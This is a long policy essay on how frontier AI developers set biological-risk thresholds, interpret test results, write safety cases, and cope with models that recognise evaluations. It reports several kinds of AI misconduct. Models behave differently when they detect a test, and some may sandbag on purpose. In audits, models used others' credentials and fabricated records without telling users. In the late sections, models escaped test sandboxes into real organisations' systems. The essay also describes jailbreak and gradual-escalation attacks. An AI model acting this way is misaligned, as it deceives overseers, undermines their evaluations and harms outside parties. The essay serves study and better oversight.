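OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds distinguish known weapons from new ones, while Google DeepMind's differ by the amount of harm. All three sets also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's includes radiological and nuclear ones.

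The same test result could put a model over one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI's High threshold concerns creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 also requires help with deploying it. A model that could help a biology graduate create a threat but not deploy it would probably count as High at OpenAI and might not reach CB-1. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, has four levels. A model that substantially helps someone with a science education make a known weapon is High, but one that does the same for a low-skilled person is Critical. OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats and full automation.

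The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of team succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best models of 2023 and 8% with a new model. The new model makes success four times as likely against the 2021 baseline and 1.6 times as likely against the 2023 baseline. A later baseline makes every new model look safer because it already includes the help that earlier models gave.

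Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI requires safeguards before it offers a model at High to outsiders, and its framework requires it to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones for models over CB-1, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. It promises to apply these protections to more kinds of use for models over CB-2. Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk at either level. At the critical level it also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

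Some models have probably crossed the lower thresholds already. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's definitions, describes Claude Mythos Preview as likely to have crossed CB-1. Developers of such a model can no longer show that it lacks the ability.

None of the thresholds in the table includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. The other companies' terms, "significantly" and "material", are similarly open to interpretation. The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers, so developers that use it to show compliance will have to give the AI Office more exact definitions than these.

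Companies also revise their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, which had referred to help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but the threshold may be harder to reach, because a model could be very useful to a team of experts without replacing a world-leading specialist. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

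### What the frameworks leave out

METR found that nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. These counts don't measure how demanding the commitments are. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure this in December 2025 with the 65 criteria they had adapted from older industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments their competitors had already made.

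All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, and then link that limit to two measurements, one of how dangerous the model is and one of how well the safeguards work. For example, once a model could help more than a stated share of novices, the safeguards would have to stop a stated share of attacks. If the company couldn't meet that safeguard requirement, it would pause.

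The scores record only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers Google's April update an improvement but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. A violation would be easy to show if the developer had promised to stop at a 5% success rate, but much harder if it had promised to keep risk "acceptable". The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid numerical thresholds unless regulators require them.

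### Four rules for setting the limit

An absolute limit keeps the risk from a model below a fixed level, whatever other developers do. Suppose 50 people a year seriously try to use a particular model in a catastrophic attack, and a government accepts a one in 1,000 chance per year that any of them will succeed. The chance of success per attempt then has to stay below about one in 50,000. Engineers in older industries often work with such limits. For AI, someone would have to estimate the number of attackers, and a small error in that estimate could matter more than any test score.

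In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It now recommends strict standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if others don't. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

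Under the second rule, a new model must be no more dangerous than those already available. Google DeepMind lets its staff take other companies' models into account, because releasing its own model probably adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. The argument is strongest when the other model is open, because anyone who wants it can already get it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed over essentially this comparison in the Fable 5 dispute.

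The second rule is weak because small increases add up. Tests can't reliably detect small differences, so a model that is 10% more helpful to attackers than the last one may pass as no worse. If each release then becomes the comparison for the next, the eighth new model could be more than twice as helpful to attackers as the original, since 1.1^8 is about 2.1. Two rivals could also each justify a release by pointing to the other's model. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together.

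Anthropic's version makes it harder to use this comparison casually. If the company considers the risk from the industry's models high and relies on the comparison to go ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain what it did to warn the public and policymakers. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These requirements don't limit how far the risk can rise.

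A third rule avoids this drift by comparing every model with what people can do without AI. A regulator might allow a model to make a novice's success at most 1.5 times as likely. This baseline doesn't change, so a series of small increases eventually reaches the limit. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions already include this comparison but don't set a maximum increase. But the baseline will become harder to measure. By 2030, it may be difficult to find science students who haven't learned their subject with help from AI, or websites that AI didn't help to write.

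Under the last rule, a model passes if its benefits outweigh its risks, which is how regulators approve medicines with serious side effects. Anthropic must explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing it openly outweigh the risks. A rule that ignored benefits would treat a model that speeds up vaccine research the same as an equally risky one that writes advertisements. But at present the developer estimates both the benefits and the risks itself, and it profits from the release.

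### One trial, different verdicts

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that shows how much the choice of rule matters. They had 153 novices attempt a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole series (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so one more success in the AI group would have made the results almost identical.

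A later analysis of the same trial pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two results can differ in direction because the first counts only people who finished every task, while the second also includes the results of the many people who completed some tasks and failed others.

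In the table, the 1% and 1.5-times limits are invented.

| Rule | Argument for a pass | Argument for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1% of novices complete the series with the model | People without AI did at least as well, so the model isn't the cause | 5.2% is more than 1% |
| No worse than existing models | If a new model gave the same results, it would be no worse than those of mid-2025 | The trial didn't compare a new model with an old one |
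| Success no more than 1.5 times as likely as without AI | The best estimate is 1.4 | The interval reaches 2.62 |
| Benefits greater than risks | The same help would let honest students learn laboratory work faster | A rare misuse could outweigh all of that help |

The third rule doesn't specify whether to use the best estimate or the upper end of the interval, and the verdict depends on that choice. If a developer must show that its model is safe, the model fails because the trial couldn't rule out a large increase. If a regulator must show that the model is dangerous, the model passes because the trial couldn't rule out a decrease either. A standard therefore needs to assign the burden of proof as well as set a limit.

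Novices with AI did no better at the whole series, even though AI models score well on written biology tests. Someone inclined to reassurance would stress this finding, which counts against treating such scores as a direct measure of danger. Someone more worried would answer that the models were from mid-2025 and that newer ones are much more capable. They could add that a determined attacker might spend longer on the work than a volunteer, or recruit someone with training.

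The trial was also too small to settle the question. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates of about 0.2 to nearly 3. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and about 1,600 in each to detect a rise to 1.4 times that rate. A trial with 320 people per group would be expensive but possible, perhaps as a project shared by several developers. The larger trial would be hard to repeat for every new model.

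Even a well-funded trial may produce results too late to inform the release it was meant for. A standards body could run a large trial once a year and use quicker tests in between, provided it checked whether the quicker tests predicted the trial's results.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers try to get a forbidden answer from a model 1,000 times and never succeed. To find out how much this proves, let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of *n* attempts succeeds is

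(1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gets through *n* test attempts without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 attempts, that limit is 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day and each use is as risky as a test attempt, there could be up to 30,000 failures a day, though the actual number might be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million attempts without a failure.

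Most uses of a model are harmless, so the figure of 30,000 failures a day applies only if the test attempts resembled everyday use. If they resembled dangerous requests, and one use in 10,000 is such a request, the model would receive 1,000 dangerous requests a day and fail on up to three. The same clean result supports both figures, so a report of it has to state what the attempts were meant to represent.

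Direct testing quickly becomes impossible for rare catastrophes. Showing that a system meets the absolute limit of one success in 50,000 attempts would require about 150,000 novices to try and fail, almost a thousand times as many as took part in the trial. No developer could recruit that many, and nobody would let them attempt a real attack. Evidence for a limit this low has to combine several sources, such as tests of each step in an attack and of each layer of safeguards.

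A rule of "no failures allowed" depends partly on luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a failure, so only about one in three equally safe models would pass. A fairer rule would set a maximum failure rate and require enough attempts to measure whether a model meets it.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 versions each of 20 tricks, and that if one version of a trick fails, they all do. The testers have made only 20 independent attempts, so the upper limit on the share of such tricks that work is about 14%, not 0.3%. Counting prompts overstates the evidence unless testers also report how different the prompts were.

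Attackers create a bigger problem because they don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose a model's safeguards fail for one wording in 100,000. A test of 1,000 random wordings would miss the weakness 99% of the time, but an attacker who used a program to try 100,000 wordings would have about a 63% chance of finding one that worked. The attacker could then reuse that wording and post it online. It would work nearly every time for anyone who copied it, even though the model hadn't changed since the test missed the weakness.

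The 3/*n* limit is therefore useful for accidental failures, such as dangerous advice given to an ordinary user who didn't ask for it. For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to find a weakness is more informative than a failure rate. Testers could report that a team of a stated size and skill spent a stated number of hours and found no attack that succeeded repeatedly. Such a result wouldn't rule out weaknesses. A bypass came to light within days of Fable 5's launch, after thousands of hours of attacks had found no universal jailbreak.

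A pass mark for safeguards should also cover what the developer does after an attack succeeds. Anthropic recommends that the industry detect misuse and act on it quickly. If a developer usually notices a new bypass within an hour and closes it within a day, an attacker who needs weeks of help has a much harder task. Testers can measure the developer's response by attacking a live system without warning the staff who monitor it. The developer of an open model has no equivalent way to respond.

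### Safety cases as an alternative

Since no single score can decide whether a system passes, many researchers and developers favour safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to other fields, including healthcare, high-rise building safety and the manufacture of cars that use machine learning. A regulator that relies on them typically sets a goal and leaves the company to argue that its design meets that goal.

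Engineers begin by listing what could go wrong, who could be harmed and how much risk is acceptable. They then state a main claim, break it into smaller claims, give evidence for each and explain why the evidence supports it. They often draw the result as a diagram so a reviewer can trace every claim to its support.

For an imagined AI model, the main claim might be that offering it online won't significantly raise the chance that a small group makes a known biological weapon. The developer could support this with four narrower claims:

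- The model gives novices little extra help even without safeguards. The evidence is a randomised trial.
- Its safeguards stop most people who ask for such help. The evidence is hours of attack by skilled testers.
- Staff would notice and cut off someone who got past the safeguards. The evidence is a series of unannounced exercises.
- Outsiders can't steal the model and run it without safeguards. The evidence is a security test.

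If the trial showed substantial uplift, the first claim would fail and the case would depend on the other three. The developer might then need more hours of attack testing or stricter limits on access. The fourth claim would become essential, because anyone who stole the model could remove the filters and avoid the monitoring. A fixed pass mark for the trial alone would produce the same result whether or not the other protections existed.

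The case must also state its assumptions. This one assumes that the testers were about as skilled as real attackers and that the developer doesn't change the filters after the test. If either assumption stops being true, the developer has to revise the case, even if every original test result was correct.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method's substance. In most published AI examples, the developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. Aerospace engineers test engines too, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an aircraft's safety also depends on decisions they made throughout its design. A full safety case for AI would start before training, with questions such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and continue until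 the developer withdrew the model.

They also criticise an example that goes straight from a test result to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument that the test would have revealed such a risk if it existed. Every test that finds no risk needs such an argument, and a good safety case requires the developer to write it down where others can challenge it.

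Developers have begun to use safety cases. Google DeepMind reviews one before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended this to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. Reviews at several stages partly address the complaint that safety cases come too late.

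### The problem of comparing arguments

Anthropic, too, now sets out what a developer would need to argue, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models. For models over the CB-1 threshold, for example, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

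The main objection to safety cases as an industry standard is that they are hard to compare. A reviewer can compare two scores from the same test in seconds, provided the testers worked the same way, but two safety cases may run to hundreds of pages, rest on different evidence and assume different attackers. The reviewer could find both persuasive and still not know which model was safer. A company with good writers and lawyers might also get a weak case accepted, while a smaller one with a safer model struggled to present its evidence.

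Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a related danger, in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for frontier AI, worries that they could harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. A person who has to defend the claim that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers should gather evidence about risk throughout development and let it shape the case. That is how the method should work, but a developer racing its competitors has a strong incentive to do otherwise.

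One remedy would be to standardise more of what goes into a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard rules, because the method depends on fitting the argument to the system. But a standards body could leave the argument to the developer and standardise only the parts whose differences make comparison impossible. It could require every developer to use the same baseline year, describe the same three or four types of attacker, and report the results of the same core tests, including those that went badly.

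The body could also keep a few fixed limits inside the safety case. For example, if a model gave uplift above a set level in a shared trial, the developer couldn't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and would have to show that its safeguards work. This would leave less room for clever argument where the evidence is best, while still allowing judgement where no test yet measures the risk directly.

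Someone would still have to accept or reject each case. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether all relevant developers' arguments are adequate. Until then, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on its risk reports. At OpenAI, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. Under its framework, Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an unnamed internal body.

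### Which disagreements data could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. A larger trial could measure how much, if at all, current models help novices at laboratory work. Developers could pool their records to estimate how often people ask for help with weapons and how long a new bypass keeps working. Researchers could ask experts at which steps real weapons programmes usually fail, to check whether success at harmless laboratory tasks predicts success at dangerous ones. None of this would require the companies to agree on a pass mark first.

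Better data would also narrow some disputes that look like differences of principle. Someone who supports an absolute limit and someone who prefers a comparison with life before AI may disagree about a 1.4-fold increase. But both would pass the model if a trial with several thousand people found no increase, and both would probably fail it if the trial found a tenfold increase, unless it had strong safeguards. The choice of rule matters most for results in between, such as those from the 153 novices.

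Other disputes would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone knew that releasing a model would add a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an engineered pandemic and speed up the development of several medicines. Patients waiting for those medicines might accept the risk, while people who expected no benefit might not. No experiment can establish which group is right. The choice of baseline is partly this kind of dispute, because it determines whether the public must accept the risk that earlier models have already added.

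The people who gain from a release and those who bear the risk are often different. The developer earns the revenue and paying customers get to use the model, but a pandemic would also reach people in countries where the company doesn't sell it. Those people have no say in any of the three companies' thresholds. A developer can reasonably judge whether its filters work, but it has a much weaker claim to decide what chance of disaster everyone else should accept.

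Different people should therefore answer the two kinds of question. Engineers from the companies and outside laboratories could agree on measurable baselines, trial methods and how to report uncertainty. A public authority could set the acceptable level of risk and decide whether doubt counts for or against release. If it published a figure, such as one in 1,000 per year, critics could argue that it was too high or too low, which they can't do with "acceptable" or "significant" because each developer can define those words differently for each model.

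## Do results still predict behaviour once developers and models know the test?

A model can reach a published pass mark without becoming safer. Developers may tune the model to the test, or the questions may leak into its training data. Scores may also rise until the test no longer distinguishes between models. A model may also recognise the test and not behave as it would with a real user. This problem is the hardest to fix, because new questions don't help if they still look like test questions.

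### Tuning to the test

Some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side of their cars for the small-overlap crash test. That wasn't cheating, and AI developers can also tune a model to a test in good faith. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. If the score is the share of questions about suicide that a model refuses, a model that refuses all of them gets full marks. But a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help, so a developer that trained for this score would fail the people the test should protect.

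Developers can also raise a score by choosing among versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally safe, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3 points, too high. A developer that releases that version can report its score truthfully, but a 3-point lead over an equally safe rival that tested one version is luck. A standard could prevent this by requiring a final score on questions the developer did not use to choose the version.

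### Leaked questions and full marks

Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so a published test can end up in their training data. A model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Developers don't always keep track of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this because it had also used the public test questions. It replaced a chart of the model's scores on those questions with its scores on a semi-private set that the company hadn't used for training.

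Answers can also leak while a test is under way. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where some of the benchmark's answers are also available. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the model solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could measure the effect because the system left a record of its searches, but there is no such record when a model remembers an answer from training.

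Even a secret test stops being useful when models can answer nearly every question in it. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps most of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics test, private. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. These corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to solve, the best early score would have been only about 9% on the rest.

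Saturation matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Once every new model passes a bottleneck test, the result can't show whether a model is just above the level of concern or far above it.

### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that detected when it was being tested. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Regulators measured these gases in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. Using the same sequence in every laboratory made results easy to compare, but it also allowed software to recognise the test.

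From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. During a test, the car runs on rollers, nobody steers, and the speed follows a published pattern. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and a car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount.

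The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed the gap while hoping to show that diesels built for strict US limits were cleaner than those sold in Europe. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California laboratory.

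The researchers published their road measurements in 2014 but didn't know what caused the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted what the original software did only in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

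European officials already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and had been working on a road test since 2011, which the scandal made urgent. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to be driven with portable emissions equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. The test has no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The road limit was at first 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 it was 1.43 times for new types, or about 114.

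The EU also made carmakers tell the approving authority about software that changes how the emission controls work. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. The EU kept the laboratory test alongside the road test because a fixed test is still the better way to compare two cars.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

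Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect the emissions test, so investigators could find it in the software and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model can learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how testers would assess it during training that aimed only to improve its abilities. A developer can't remove this behaviour by deleting a line of code, and the test results may mislead the developer as much as a regulator.

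A model that recognises a test may look better or worse than it would in ordinary use, whereas Volkswagen's software always made the car look cleaner. The model may behave well because it treats the scenario as monitored, or badly because it treats it as a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

A developer could still copy Volkswagen by training a model to fail hacking tasks that resemble the official ones. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers the possibility that people could instruct a model to underperform, and also that the model could choose to. A shared standard should forbid developers from making models underperform on tests, and inspectors would need access to training records to enforce the ban.

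### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers often estimate this rate by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

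Li and colleagues instead asked models directly. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need. The record's score was the share of answers that suggested a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models in the test.

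These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or act on it. The models could also have answered dishonestly, and the real records came from public collections that may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. Even so, newer models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi infers that later versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course, which is far more than that comparison supports.

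On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing test results with real use. They tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning referred to a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

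Success depended heavily on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The mistake is understandable, since a careful agent should ignore planted instructions, and a warning in a file can look like one.

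OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them. It would be much less useful for setting a pass mark. If two models both scored 50% in the test and their gaps were at opposite ends of the reported range, one would succeed about 60% of the time in real use and the other 87%. If the law required 80% in real use, the test couldn't show which model met it. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample, but a regulator would need this kind of comparison before relying on a fixed score.

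A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily have a hidden plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam is more worried about the future, and wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Both could be right, because the evidence Mallen describes comes partly from tests that may become less reliable.

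### What a single prompt misses

Anthropic's November paper also criticises tests that consist of one prompt and one reply, as AILuminate does. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper's warning that people get harmful information out of a model by "gradual escalation", so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

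Judging whole conversations instead of single replies lowers the pass rate substantially, even without escalation. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A model that passes 98% of single prompts would then pass about 82% of ten-reply conversations. Gradual pressure would presumably lower that rate further.

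These simulations are harder to standardise than a fixed list of prompts. Each conversation can go differently, so testers have to run many of them. The model that plays the user is also part of the test harness, and a more persuasive one will produce more failures. Two laboratories that want comparable results would need to use the same version of that model and give it the same instructions.

Anthropic recommends that developers check automated judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and record enough detail for others to repeat the test. It also recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, as China's chatbot rules already require.

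### When models get out of the test

A test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI reported that the models had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and had tried to get information about it.

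Anthropic then reviewed records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces these to a misconfigured environment at an outside company, where the models were deliberately running without safeguards against hacking. UK AISI reported a similar incident in August, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

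Test containment failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, whatever the models' motives. Anthropic also blames its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Such failures are more dangerous in a strong hacking test, because testers measure full ability by using a version of the model that rarely refuses and giving it a command line, which also equips it to attack real systems.

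A shared testing standard should therefore include rules for containment as well as for scoring. It could require testers to prove, before each test, that the model can't reach outside systems. During the test, someone should be able to see what the model is doing and stop it. If a model gets out, the testers should discard its score, because it may have found hidden answers. They should also warn other laboratories that use the same testing software, since a flaw in it would expose them all.

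Strict containment also makes a test less realistic. In response to its incidents, Anthropic paused many evaluations that give models internet access and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need that access. A simulated internet is safer, but a capable model may notice that the websites are fake.

### New questions and realistic settings

Held-out questions deal well with leakage and make tuning harder, but experts have to write, check and replace them. If a standards body needed 200 new hacking tasks every quarter, and each took two days of expert work, that would take 1,600 days a year, or about seven full-time specialists, for one danger in one language. Programs could reduce this work by changing names and numbers in existing tasks, but developers could then train models on the common pattern.

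Testing a model on its developer's servers also exposes the held-out questions to the developer. The developer can promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but the tester has to either trust that promise or run the test on computers where the developer can't read the questions. With open models, testers can avoid this problem by running the models on their own machines.

Replacing test questions often, as in the quarterly updates Hassabis proposes, keeps a test from becoming saturated and limits the damage from a leak, but it makes a model's score harder to compare with last year's. A model can still recognise a new or secret question as a test from its style, its invented company names or a convenient opportunity to misbehave.

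OpenAI tries to remove these cues by having a new model continue real conversations stripped of identifying details. For tasks that use tools, another model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original software project. Any inconsistency in those responses can still reveal the simulation. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so testers would have to recheck its realism for each generation.

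Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish recognition scores alongside safety results. This would take little effort and would let regulators give less weight to good behaviour in a test that models easily recognise, though regulators still wouldn't know how much recognition had changed the models' behaviour.

OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors that try to provoke misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. Because the tasks change with the model's responses, developers can't train for an exact set of questions. But one model may face a more inventive audit than another, so the results can't be compared directly. OpenAI turns the failures it confirms into fixed tests that any later model can take.

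### Looking inside the model and watching it after release

Researchers can sometimes detect that a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it. They train a simple classifier to distinguish tests from real use based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can then alter the part of the activations linked to recognition and run the test again. If the model misbehaves more often after the change, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour.

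This is the nearest equivalent to reading Volkswagen's code, but it is much less certain. The classifier may miss other ways in which the model represents a test, and altering the activations may affect more than the model's recognition of the test. Outsiders can do this on open models but need the developer's help with closed ones. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will examine the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

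Monitoring after release is closer to Europe's road test because it measures behaviour in real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for possible harm after every reply. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Since June it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

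Monitoring also involves a lot of work. If people had ten million conversations a day with a model and one in 10,000 was harmful, the system would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, so staff would need the priority scores to decide what to read first. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, which may itself miss some misuse.

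Carmakers could recall cars that polluted too much, but monitoring can't undo an attack that a model has already helped with. Rare failures may also take months to appear, and developers can't monitor an open model running on other people's computers. For serious dangers, developers should therefore use monitoring to check whether the tests before release were right, not to replace them. They could publish predicted failure rates before launch and compare them with what they find afterwards.

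### Secrecy and openness

A test's owner has to hide the questions from developers, but this also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public, but that also made it easier for models to learn the answers. Few outsiders could have checked FrontierMath this way, because most of its problems were private. Publishing tests on weapons or hacking might also help an attacker.

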